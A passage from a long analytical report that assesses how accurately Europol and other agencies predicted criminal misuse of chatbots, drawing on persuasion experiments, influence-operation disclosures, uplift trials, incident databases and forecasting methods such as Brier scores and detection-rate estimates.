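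Image generators cause most of the recorded harm, and text chatbots cause little of it. Europol attributes synthetic material to image and video models. In NCMEC's breakdown, chat-based exploitation is part of a category with about 3,000 reports, compared with 182,000 in the imagery categories. But the distinction between chatbots and image generators is becoming less clear. The IWF has found "companion" websites that offer both sexual conversations with simulated child characters and the ability to generate illegal images. Some people reached these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media.

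Europol may still have been right about grooming, despite the low number for chat. If an offender asks a chatbot to draft a message and then sends it through another app, neither company sees the whole crime. Reports of online enticement, which includes grooming, rose by 158 per cent in 2025 to 1.4 million, but this isn't evidence for Europol's prediction because a new American law had just required companies to report enticement.

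### Can chatbots change political opinions?

Europol wrote that ChatGPT would let people "generate and spread messages reflecting a specific narrative with relatively little effort". Chatbots can generate the messages, but spreading them requires an audience, and that audience may not be persuaded.

Experiments show that models can persuade people who are paying attention. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 received basic personal details about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81 per cent higher than in debates between humans. Without those details, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage.

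Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that using personal details did little to make the models more persuasive. Given the study's size, this result is probably the better guide. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive, but both methods tended to make its claims less accurate. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model, and more than a third of the conversation's effect remained after a month.

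*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how conversations with AI models about real elections changed voters' views. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier American elections. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved around 10 points.

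These are substantial effects for one conversation, but the participants had agreed to have it, whereas a propagandist first has to get people to listen. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included that step in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. They found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements among people exposed to them. Including the cost of reaching voters, they estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. However, they judged that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand, so chatbots may still reach fewer people even if they cost less per persuaded voter.

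### What happened to real campaigns

The operations that OpenAI described in October 2026 also differed mainly in whether they found an audience. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the company banned accounts belonging to Russian and Iranian campaigns. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, apparently with local staff who did not know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of the resulting claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them.

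The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written social media comments were closest to what Europol had warned about, but seem to have attracted little attention. The material that spread further relied on forged documents, local staff or outlets willing to publish it.

None of this shows how many people changed their minds. An official denial proves that a claim reached officials, but not that the public believed it, and an article may have few readers. OpenAI might also have missed a more careful and more successful operation.

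### Did Europol get its priorities right?

Europol was right that chatbots would make propaganda easier to write, and the campaigns confirm that governments use them for this. Europol did not predict how many people the propaganda would persuade. The experiments give good reason to worry about persuasion in long conversations, but Europol warned about mass-produced messages, and the evidence that those influence people is much weaker.

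Europol's warning about grooming remains plausible but largely untested. Europol deserves a little credit for mentioning synthetic media, which also includes the cloned voices some fraudsters now use. But in its public report it didn't connect synthetic media to child abuse imagery, which turned out to be one of the clearest harms of generative AI.

Europol never formally ranked the dangers, and there is no common scale for comparing the harm to an abused child with the harm to a misled voter. But if its aim was to prepare police for what came next, its emphasis was wrong. Europol would have been much more likely to put child abuse imagery near the top if it had reviewed generative AI as a whole instead of one text chatbot.

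## Why do the warnings, the experiments and the records disagree?

Much of the disagreement arises because people study different crimes, offenders and models, then compare the results as if they had studied the same thing. Some of the disagreement is real, and settling it would take better records of actual misuse than anyone has. The organisations that produce the evidence also gain from particular conclusions, which can affect what they study and publish.

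### How the studies differ

Police agencies and experimenters mostly study different crimes. Europol's 2026 assessment focuses on online fraud, cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation. Most controlled trials of misuse are about biology, partly because AI companies' safety policies concentrate on weapons that could kill many people. Gupta and colleagues, for example, used only scenarios in which the attacker aimed to cause at least 100 casualties, which excludes crimes such as phishing. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of recorded AI incidents with developers' documentation of their models, which found that developers pay little attention to fraud and manipulation. A trial that finds chatbots give no benefit in the laboratory is therefore no reason to doubt a police warning about scams.

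Europol's 2023 workshops examined what ChatGPT could do and found that it could explain many kinds of crime, though everything it explained was already online. A trial measures what a model adds to the tools people already have. If the comparison group had a search engine, the trial would measure only any time ChatGPT saved or mistakes it prevented, because that group could find the same information online.

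That baseline is also changing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that search engines increasingly include AI, so a control group with ordinary internet access may be using a language model without meaning to. Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries in their control group's search results. This made the comparison cleaner but gave the control group a worse search engine than most people now have.

The experiments test volunteers rather than criminals, and it isn't obvious which group a model would help more. Hong and colleagues recruited people through advertisements, paid them by the hour with a bonus for completing the study, and barred them from studying at home or posting questions on forums. Criminals can study when they like, choose easier targets, and find accomplices with skills they lack, as scam operations do. On the other hand, Romero-Severson and colleagues expect most laboratory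 trials to use college students, who tend to be motivated and already know how to use AI, whereas many criminals have neither advantage.

Criminals can also keep trying, which changes the size of the uplift. Suppose an attempt succeeds 5 per cent of the time without a model and 10 per cent with one. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 64 per cent without the model and 88 per cent with it. The ratio falls from 2 to about 1.4, but the difference grows from 5 percentage points to 24. A trial that allows one attempt could therefore make the model look more important to a persistent criminal than it is if people quote the ratio, or less important if they quote the difference.

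The studies also differed in their safeguards. In RAND's hacking trial, half of the participants with AI had requests refused, while Hong and colleagues used models without the usual safety filters. Neither trial measured the help a criminal gets from an unreliable jailbreak, which falls somewhere between the two. Gupta and colleagues tested a model before its release and used the results to decide on safeguards, so their findings don't describe the product customers received.

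Finally, experimental results become outdated as models improve. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the length of task models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate had held since the trial ended, task length would have grown about threefold by the trial's publication and 18-fold by November 2026. These are largely software tasks, so the growth does not imply an 18-fold improvement in people's laboratory skills. But a trial of mid-2025 models is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

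As models improve, a finding of little uplift becomes less relevant, while a warning that doesn't say when the harm will occur becomes more likely to come true. An agency can therefore seem to have been right even if the evidence was against it when it issued the warning.

Some disagreement remains after allowing for all this. Europol claimed in 2025 that AI had greatly lowered the barriers to digital crime, while Hughes and colleagues found that most beginners on underground forums got little useful help. Both concern real offenders, and for hacking they can't both be right about the typical beginner. Only records of what criminals did could settle the matter.

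### Who notices misuse, and who reports it?

Records contain the misuse that somebody looked for, noticed and reported. Europol gives an example unrelated to chatbots. It says the Philippines remains a hotspot for live-streamed child abuse, probably in part because English and fast internet are widespread there. It also thinks the country's efforts against the crime and its cooperation with foreign police help explain why so many cases come to light. Intelligence suggests that many victims live in other regions, where the abuse is "under-detected". A country that investigates seriously can therefore appear to have more abuse than one that doesn't.

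In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI systems, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn that the number of accounts an AI company bans depends on how much it invests in detection. A low number could mean that the company has few criminal customers or that it has few investigators looking for them.

Even when companies report honestly, their counts are hard to compare. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. Anthropic banned at least 832 accounts for malicious hacking in one year. The difference isn't evidence that Claude attracts more criminals than ChatGPT, because one network can use many accounts, and OpenAI's total covers scams and propaganda as well as hacking.

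Companies also see only part of what happens. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people behind these operations combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several models at different stages. Two companies might then each report the same operation, or each see too little of it to become suspicious. Neither can see what a criminal does with an open-weight model on their own computer. Companies then choose which cases to publish, and an unusual case makes a better report than a routine one, such as a translated scam email.

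Victim complaints have a different bias. They overrepresent crimes in which the use of AI is obvious, such as a fake video of a celebrity, compared with those in which AI only wrote the messages. The FBI's count has this bias, but it can also overstate AI use because it includes complaints that merely mention AI.

Court files are more detailed, because investigators can sometimes recover a suspect's whole conversation with a chatbot. But they only cover cases with a suspect, and careful criminals are less likely to be identified. Prosecutors also have to prove what the defendant did, so they don't need to establish whether he could have done it without the chatbot. Defendants may also have reason to exaggerate the chatbot's role.

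### What the incident databases count

Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents of all kinds. Allmendinger and colleagues combined three of them, removed duplicates and reports without actual harm, and were left with 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. More than two thirds came from a monitor that groups news articles automatically and is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The companies that supplied or used the AI had themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents.

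These databases depend heavily on journalists. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database, one of the three, favours visible and newsworthy events. Misinformation incidents may be overrepresented in it, because people who spread misinformation want attention and the press likes to write about politics. Successful fraudsters avoid attention, and their victims may be too embarrassed to contact a newspaper. Trout and colleagues think that underreporting in this database is getting worse, which could happen if journalists lose interest as incidents become ordinary.

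A single "incident" can also cover several events. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* covers groups linked to the Islamic State and al-Qaeda, individual attackers, propaganda and the findings of several studies. AI wrote both the summary and the explanation of why the entry counts as an incident. The explanation describes AI's role as "pivotal" because it provided information that facilitated the harm, but the public evidence on these attacks hasn't established this. The OECD says that the monitor's contents don't represent its official views, but a researcher who downloads thousands of entries could easily miss that disclaimer.

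Missing dates also make trends harder to identify. Allmendinger and colleagues could match 1,901 incidents in their collection to company filings, but they found when the harm began for only 1,036 of them. For the other 865, they had to use the date in the database. A sudden rise in incidents may therefore partly reflect when people heard about them rather than when they happened.

### How 100 known cases can mean 200 or 10,000

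The total number of cases depends on the detection rate, the share of real cases that get into the records:

**Estimated total = known genuine cases ÷ detection rate**

Suppose investigators know of 100 genuine cases in which criminals used a chatbot for some type of crime:

| Detection rate | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 50% | 200 |
| 10% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 |

If 100 cases are on record, an agency that assumes only 1 per cent of crimes involving chatbots are recorded will infer 10,000 crimes and see a crisis. A sceptic who assumes a much higher rate will infer a few hundred and dismiss the problem. Both can report the cases accurately and still disagree, because the records don't show what share of crimes goes unrecorded.

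A rise in known cases is just as ambiguous. If the count doubles from 100 to 200 in a year, the true total could have doubled, stayed the same or halved:

| Detection rate, first year | Detection rate, second year | Total, first year | Total, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 5% | 10% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 20% | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Detection can improve quickly when a company hires investigators or a reporting form gets a new box for AI. The formula also works only if the recorded cases are genuine. Most of the AI-related child abuse reports in the United States in early 2025 did not concern AI-generated images, so dividing that count by any detection rate would have made the error larger.

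Unequal detection can make the smaller group of criminals look like the larger one. Suppose 80 of 100 known cases involve beginners and 20 involve professionals. If investigators detect 20 per cent of the beginners but only 2 per cent of the professionals, the true totals are 400 beginners and 1,000 professionals. This may be a serious problem for hacking, where some of the best evidence about beginners exists because they left their instructions or security holes behind.

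Statisticians can sometimes estimate the detection rate by comparing two lists. If the first list has 100 cases and the second has 80, of which 20 are also on the first, then the first list seems to contain a quarter of all cases, which implies a total of 400. But the method works only if the lists are independent. Two databases built from the same newspapers will share too many cases, which makes the detection rate look too high and the total too low. Comparing company bans with police files would be better, if both sides were willing to share them.

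### Who gains from each conclusion?

Police agencies want powers and money, and alarming assessments help them ask for both. Europol's 2026 assessment says police forces must invest in AI and advocate for stronger data retention and lawful access. In its foreword, Europol's director complains that "restrictive data retention policies" often leave investigators without crucial data. A 2023 note by the Council of the EU discussed the ChatGPT report alongside a Europol "sandbox" where police could train AI on operational data. This doesn't show that Europol wrote the report to promote the sandbox. Police may also be right that they need more data, and they meet real obstacles in their work. But Europol itself describes its assessment as a "law enforcement centric view", so it should be read as a police perspective.

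AI companies have reasons both to play down misuse and to dramatise it. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between states and individuals. OpenAI's account protects it from blame, while Anthropic's makes its models seem powerful and its investigators vigilant. Both accounts could be accurate, since models improved a lot in the 11 months between them. Practitioners interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems escaping human control, recommended treating AI companies as interested parties. One said dramatic stories about AI can help companies commercially and with investors.

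Companies can also limit what outsiders publish. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a subject unrelated to misuse. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Readers know about the redactions because METR had insisted on the right to disclose them, but a company's own threat report gives no notice that anything has been left out.

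Evaluators need funding, so they benefit when a problem requires more research. In his article for METR, Luca Righetti calls for more large trials and encourages readers to apply for jobs at Active Site, which ran the laboratory trial he worked on. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, and the other was Sentinel Bio, which funds work on preventing pandemics. The two funders might well have hoped for different results. The researchers had also registered their main outcome before the trial began, which made it harder to choose a convenient one afterwards.

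Campaign groups need attention, and a headline that most chatbots fail a safety test will get more attention than a table of refusal rates. For example, Tech Against Terrorism's second test used a strict standard, which produced a striking failure rate.

A claim can still be true when the organisation making it has one of these interests. The interests probably distort what organisations choose to study and publish more than the individual facts they report, so it is more useful to ask what an organisation left out than whether it lied. Claims that others can check deserve more trust, whoever makes them. Others can easily check Europol's account of 25 arrests in a child abuse investigation, but not its statement that AI has "multiplied" the volume of abuse material.

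### Is it better to warn too early?

The best defence of an early warning is that a missed threat can cost far more than a false alarm. Suppose an agency issues 20 warnings, each leading to a $1 million precaution, and only one threat is real. If the precaution against that threat prevents $50 million in damage, the agency has spent $20 million to save $50 million, so the warnings were worth issuing even though 19 of them were wrong.

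Righetti points out that safeguards against biological misuse probably take months to develop, so a company that waits for a trial to show danger will have no reliable safeguards ready. He accepts that waiting for better evidence can be reasonable when misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten a model's safeguards later. A company can't do this reliably with an open-weight model after release, because it can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

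An agency may have good reason to take precautions under uncertainty, but that doesn't justify presenting a possibility as a fact. It can say that a threat has a 5 per cent chance of being real and still recommend acting on it. If it says instead that criminals "have already begun", readers can't tell whether they are being asked to support a precaution or respond to an emergency.

False alarms also do harm beyond the money spent on precautions. Overcautious safeguards can block legitimate scientific questions, as Righetti notes, and preparing for the wrong threat leaves police less time for real ones. The worst harm is that people stop listening to warnings. If they pay for the first 19 precautions and then ignore the one warning that matters, they spend $19 million and still suffer the $50 million in damage. The defence of false alarms is therefore strongest for rare catastrophes such as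 an epidemic, and weakest for common crimes such as fraud, where an agency could collect evidence before the damage became extreme.

A warning might also prevent what it predicts. Europol wrote in 2023 that it wanted police to anticipate and prevent abuse, and that raising awareness would help people find and close loopholes quickly. If that worked, some of the predicted crimes never happened, and it would be unfair to count those predictions as errors. But the same reasoning could excuse any failed prediction. To take this explanation seriously, we need evidence that somebody acted because of the warning and that the harm was worse where nobody did.

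Hacking provides a partial test. Hughes and colleagues found that safeguards discouraged low-level criminals, but OpenAI had safeguards before Europol published anything. Criminals also had dark LLMs and freely available models with few or no safeguards, and beginners who used those did not generally become capable hackers. This suggests that the predicted wave of unskilled hackers was late mainly because the early models weren't good enough. The test is only partial because the unguarded models were usually weaker than the best guarded ones.

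The argument is more plausible for biology, where Anthropic strengthened its safeguards partly because of its own trials. If those safeguards stopped an attack, the public might never know. But that would be a success for experiments rather than for police warnings. In fraud, the warnings may have made some potential victims more careful, but they didn't prevent criminals from using chatbots. Scam workers were using ChatGPT every day by late 2024.

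An agency that wants credit for preventing crime could predict what will happen if nobody acts, then compare places that took its advice early with places that took it late. For example, Britain's National Crime Agency has warned about criminals who turn children's public photographs into abuse imagery. If some schools remove pupils' pictures from their websites before others do, the agency could compare how often criminals target each group. The comparison would need many schools and several years, because known cases are still rare.

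## How should evaluators forecast misuse?

A forecast is checkable if it specifies an event, a deadline, a probability, and a data source that will show whether the event happened. Of the agencies that warned about chatbots, only the NCSC came close to meeting these criteria, and it named no data source.

Vague forecasts also make it hard to learn from mistakes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) points out that a prediction containing a word like "significantly" is hard to prove wrong. But if forecasters predict that damage will grow tenfold and the yearly totals barely change, they know they have to revise something.

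### One warning from 2023, rewritten

Instead of warning that phishing would become faster, more authentic and larger in scale, Europol could have published this:

> There is a 70 per cent chance that the FBI's annual figures will show losses from business email compromise at least 50 per cent higher for 2025 than for 2023.

Both percentages are only illustrations, since Europol gave no numbers. But anyone can check that losses rose by 3 per cent, which means the event did not happen.

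Europol could fairly object that it had predicted better and more numerous messages, not larger losses. A forecast closer to its wording would be that researchers would attribute at least half of a large sample of spam to AI by the end of 2025, which happened in the study by two universities and Barracuda. Europol's prediction can therefore look right or wrong depending on how somebody turns it into a testable forecast years later, so an agency should write the testable forecast itself, in advance.

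The data source can also change. The FBI might redefine a crime type or make it easier to file a complaint, so a careful forecaster states in advance what would void the forecast.

### What does "likely" mean?

The NCSC's fixed vocabulary comes from a scale that British intelligence analysts share. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives its seven ranges:

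| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

Some of these probabilities are higher than an ordinary reader might expect. When the NCSC wrote that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027", it meant a chance of at least one in four. "Almost certainly" is much riskier for the forecaster, because no more than about one in twenty of those judgements should turn out wrong.

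The guidance also discourages statements such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like judgements but give no likelihood. Europol's claim that autonomous AI "could pave the way" for AI-controlled criminal networks has this problem.

Analysts rate their confidence separately from probability, as high, moderate or low, depending on their information, their methods and how quickly the situation is changing. Two analysts might both give a threat a 60 per cent probability, one after studying thousands of cases and the other after reading three news stories. The second analyst should expect to change that figure sooner. The NCSC's public assessments of AI and hacking give likelihoods without these confidence ratings.

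A forecast that uses the scale may still be impossible to check. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC now expects that by 2028 attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical national infrastructure. The forecast has a date and a probability of 55 to 75 per cent, but nobody can score it until the NCSC says how many attacks count as "at scale" and who will count them.

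### Scoring the forecasters

The Brier score measures how far probabilities were from what happened. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

**Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²**

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1. Someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. In this example the two forecasters are invented, but the outcomes are real:

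| Event | Happened? | Cautious forecast | Squared error | Alarmist forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise losses are at least 50% higher in 2025 than in 2023 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Researchers attribute at least half of a large spam sample to AI by the end of 2025 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| The *AI Hacking Incidents* database lists a 2024 attack in which AI did some of the attack work | No | 10% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.81 |
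| **Average** | | | **0.07** | | **0.54** |

The cautious forecaster wins easily, but three questions are too few to prove much. If all three events had happened, the alarmist would have won, scoring 0.01 against the cautious forecaster's 0.54. Whoever picks the questions can influence which forecaster looks better, especially if they already know the answers. A fair contest needs dozens of questions, chosen in advance and covering more than one trend.

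With that many questions, evaluators can also measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events they put at 20 per cent should happen.

### Why rare catastrophes need other methods

The Brier score is nearly useless for judging forecasts of rare events such as a deliberate epidemic. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance at 0.3 per cent and another puts it at 1.5 per cent. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97 per cent if the first forecaster is right and 86 per cent if the second is. After ten such years, both would have almost perfect scores, and a forecaster who had put the chance at zero would have a perfect one.

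The British scale doesn't help here either, because both figures fall under "remote chance" even though one is five times the other.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) mentions a 2005 survey in which experts estimated a 50 per cent chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. A single 50 per cent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the attack happens, so the outcome could not have shown whether those experts were good forecasters.

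Aircraft engineers have a similar problem. Murray and colleagues note that American regulators require catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which is more than 114,000 years of flying for one aircraft. Nobody can test for that long, so engineers break the accident into smaller failures they can measure, then calculate how often these would coincide. Terrorism is harder to break down in this way, because an attacker who meets an obstacle can look for a way round it.

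Righetti nevertheless does something similar for epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. He separately estimates how many people could make a virus, how many of them would try, how many the authorities would stop and how often a release would grow into an epidemic. He then supposes that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning. He estimates that, without new precautions, this would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent.

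The 90 per cent ranges are very wide, at 0.02 to 1.4 per cent before the change and 0.15 to 13 per cent after it. AI could still make a difference even though the ranges overlap, because much of the uncertainty concerns things, such as how many people would try, that affect both estimates in the same direction. Six experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower median estimates of 0.1 per cent before the change and 0.6 per cent after it.

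The main advantage of this method is that researchers can test some of the steps within months. For example, they can measure how many novices complete a laboratory task, although they can't observe the yearly risk of an epidemic.

### How well have experts predicted the evidence?

Before Hong and colleagues released the results of their laboratory trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict what share of novices would complete all three core tasks.

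| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (17), median | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (30), median | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The median forecasts of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. All three groups overestimated how well novices would do and wrongly expected models to give them a clear benefit.

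Some of the error could be due to chance, because so few participants succeeded. Without models, a 95 per cent interval for the true success rate runs from roughly 2 to 15 per cent, which includes both the superforecasters' forecast of 8 per cent and the overall median forecast of 12 per cent. With models, the interval runs from about 1 to 13 per cent, so even the superforecasters' forecast was too high.

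The virologists did worst on both questions although they knew the work best, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. But their two medians suggest they expected models to multiply the success rate by only 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians suggest a doubling. When Hong and colleagues later pooled their data, they estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists may therefore have misjudged novices' abilities more than the effect of chatbots. This is only suggestive, because a ratio of two medians is a crude measure and the institute found no statistically significant differences between the groups' predictions.

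The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The forecasters' answers about future trials also became more alike, but they had seen one another's forecasts, so the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

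Experts, by contrast, underestimated how quickly the models would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025, surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched such a team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

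Models passed the test much earlier than experts expected, but once they had, they helped novices less than experts expected. These errors partly cancel out in a forecast of risk, but evaluators can't count on that happening again.

The 2025 survey also shows that conditional forecasts are hard to use. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the virologists. AI then matched them, yet the median in the later survey was still 0.3 per cent. The later survey had different respondents and a slightly broader definition of the outbreak, so this doesn't prove that forecasters were inconsistent. But it does suggest that a forecast conditional on an event may not match what forecasters will think once the event has happened.

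Conditional forecasts are more useful for judging precautions. The experts thought the risk would be 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. They thought it would be 0.4 per cent if companies also prevented jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers.

### Combining the evidence: a fraud example

Evaluators have to combine trials, records and judgement to forecast misuse. Suppose a police force wants to predict how many fake-invoice frauds will succeed next year. All the numbers in this example are invented.

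1. **Historical rate:** about 10,000 of these frauds succeeded each year before chatbots.
2. **Uplift:** in a trial using models without safeguards, people succeeded 1.4 times as often with a model. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4.
3. **Use:** fraudsters use a model in half of their attempts.
4. **Safeguards:** refusals prevent useful help in a fifth of those attempts, so models affect 40 per cent of all attempts.
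5. **Newer models:** models have improved since the trial, which multiplies the success ratio by 1.25. It is now 1.75, with an interval from 1.0 to 3.0.

The formula is:

**Forecast = historical rate × [1 + share of attempts affected × (success ratio − 1)]**

| After adjusting for | Central forecast | Range from the trial's interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift, if every fraudster used a model | 14,000 | 8,000–24,000 |
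| Share of attempts that use a model | 12,000 | 9,000–17,000 |
| Safeguards | 11,600 | 9,200–15,600 |
| Newer models | 13,000 | 10,000–18,000 |

A forecaster can avoid two mistakes by carrying the trial's whole interval through the calculation. The first is to replace 1.4 with 1 because the interval includes 1, which would give a forecast of 11,000 frauds. The second is to use 1.4 and ignore the interval, which would give a forecast of 13,000 with far too much confidence. The interval is about as wide as the one Hong and colleagues reported for a typical laboratory task, so this much uncertainty is realistic.

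The adjustments can be made in any order, but which ones are needed depends on what the trial measured. If its participants had used ordinary models that sometimes refused, the result would already reflect the safeguards, and step 4 would count them twice.

The other inputs are also uncertain. Changing one at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Input | Low and high values | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
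| Success ratio in the trial | 0.8 to 2.4 | 10,000–18,000 |
| Improvement from newer models | 1 to 2 times | 11,600–17,200 |
| Historical rate | 8,000 to 12,000 | 10,400–15,600 |
| Share of attempts that use a model | 20% to 80% | 11,200–14,800 |
| Share of those attempts that safeguards do not stop | 50% to 100% | 11,900–13,800 |

The forecast depends most on the measured uplift, and next on the guess about how capable newer models will be. That guess can go out of date quickly, as UK AISI found when new models exceeded even its revised trend for hacking ability.

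Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation to vary all the inputs at once. A computer draws a value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results measures the forecast's uncertainty.

The example also holds the number of attempts fixed. If a model lets fraudsters make twice as many of the attempts it helps with, the forecast rises from 13,000 to 20,000, so volume could matter more than any input in the table.

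The last step is to update the forecast on incidents. Suppose the force gives a 25 per cent chance to 10,000 frauds, 50 per cent to 13,000 and 25 per cent to 18,000, for an average of 13,500. By June it has received an unusually high number of reports. It judges that the chance of receiving so many would be 10 per cent in the lowest scenario and 30 per cent in each of the others. The force multiplies each scenario's probability by the chance of receiving that many reports, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. The new probabilities are 10, 60 and 30 per cent, and the average rises to 14,200.

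This is a small change for a dramatic half-year. It should be even smaller if the police force has just made fraud easier to report, because the reports would then be almost as likely in every scenario.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online post about this kind of modelling, objects that the inputs can change. Attacks might multiply if they become very profitable, and defenders who are losing money will improve their defences. He also asks whether a detailed model is more accurate than asking experts for the overall risk. Both are good objections. For fraud, at least, forecasters can test the second by publishing both kinds of forecast every year and comparing their scores.

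### Better trials and better records

No published trial has measured the uplift that matters most in the fraud example, which is how much a chatbot helps people with only basic English write convincing phishing messages. Researchers could recruit such people, give half of them a chatbot, and send the messages they write to employees of organisations that already run simulated phishing tests. This would test Europol's claim about language skills. Having each participant write as many messages as they can in an hour would also give a first estimate of the chatbot's effect on volume.

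For biology, Luca Righetti, writing for METR, says the main obstacle to more trials is finding people who can run them, not money. AI companies could pool their contributions, or government institutes could do the work. He also suggests that when decision-makers need constant evidence, a trial could run continuously, with new participants joining as new models come out. He found it very useful to record predictions before the results, because they showed how much the trial had changed people's minds.

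A repeat of the laboratory trial at the same size would detect only a big change. The forecasters who had seen the first results expected 7 per cent of novices with models to succeed in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. They may be underestimating the models again, but if they are right, researchers would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise. They would need only about 50 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 25 per cent.

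Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* suggests a cheaper way to detect an effect. Differences between groups are easier to detect when about half the participants succeed, as they did on some individual tasks. Researchers could therefore use participants' progress through the steps as a main outcome, as long as they specify this before the trial starts. Each repeat of the trial also needs its own control group, because the baseline keeps changing.

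Gupta and colleagues offer the most explicit rule for deciding whether a weapons-planning trial shows dangerous uplift. The improvement must be at least 10 per cent of the scoring scale and statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes. It must meet both requirements when people write a plan from scratch and when they revise an existing one.

Fixing the rule in advance prevents a company from moving the threshold after seeing the results. Testing both kinds of planning was worthwhile, because in at least one domain the two changed significantly in opposite directions. But requiring uplift in both is questionable, because a model that greatly helps people start from nothing could fall below the threshold if it adds little to a finished plan. The study had 527 participants but only about 45 in each group for each type of weapon, so a real effect could also miss significance.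 A safer rule would treat either kind of uplift as a warning and clear a model only if the data ruled out an effect large enough to matter.

Police records could improve a different input, the share of offenders who use models. The American child abuse reports showed what happens when a form has a single box for "Generative AI". A better form would record:

- whether AI use was confirmed, suspected, ruled out or never checked
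- what the evidence was, such as a chat history, a confession or the victim's impression
- what kind of AI it was, and what the offender used it for
- whether the offender had committed similar crimes without it

The "never checked" option is essential, because otherwise a blank box can mean either that there was no AI or that nobody looked.

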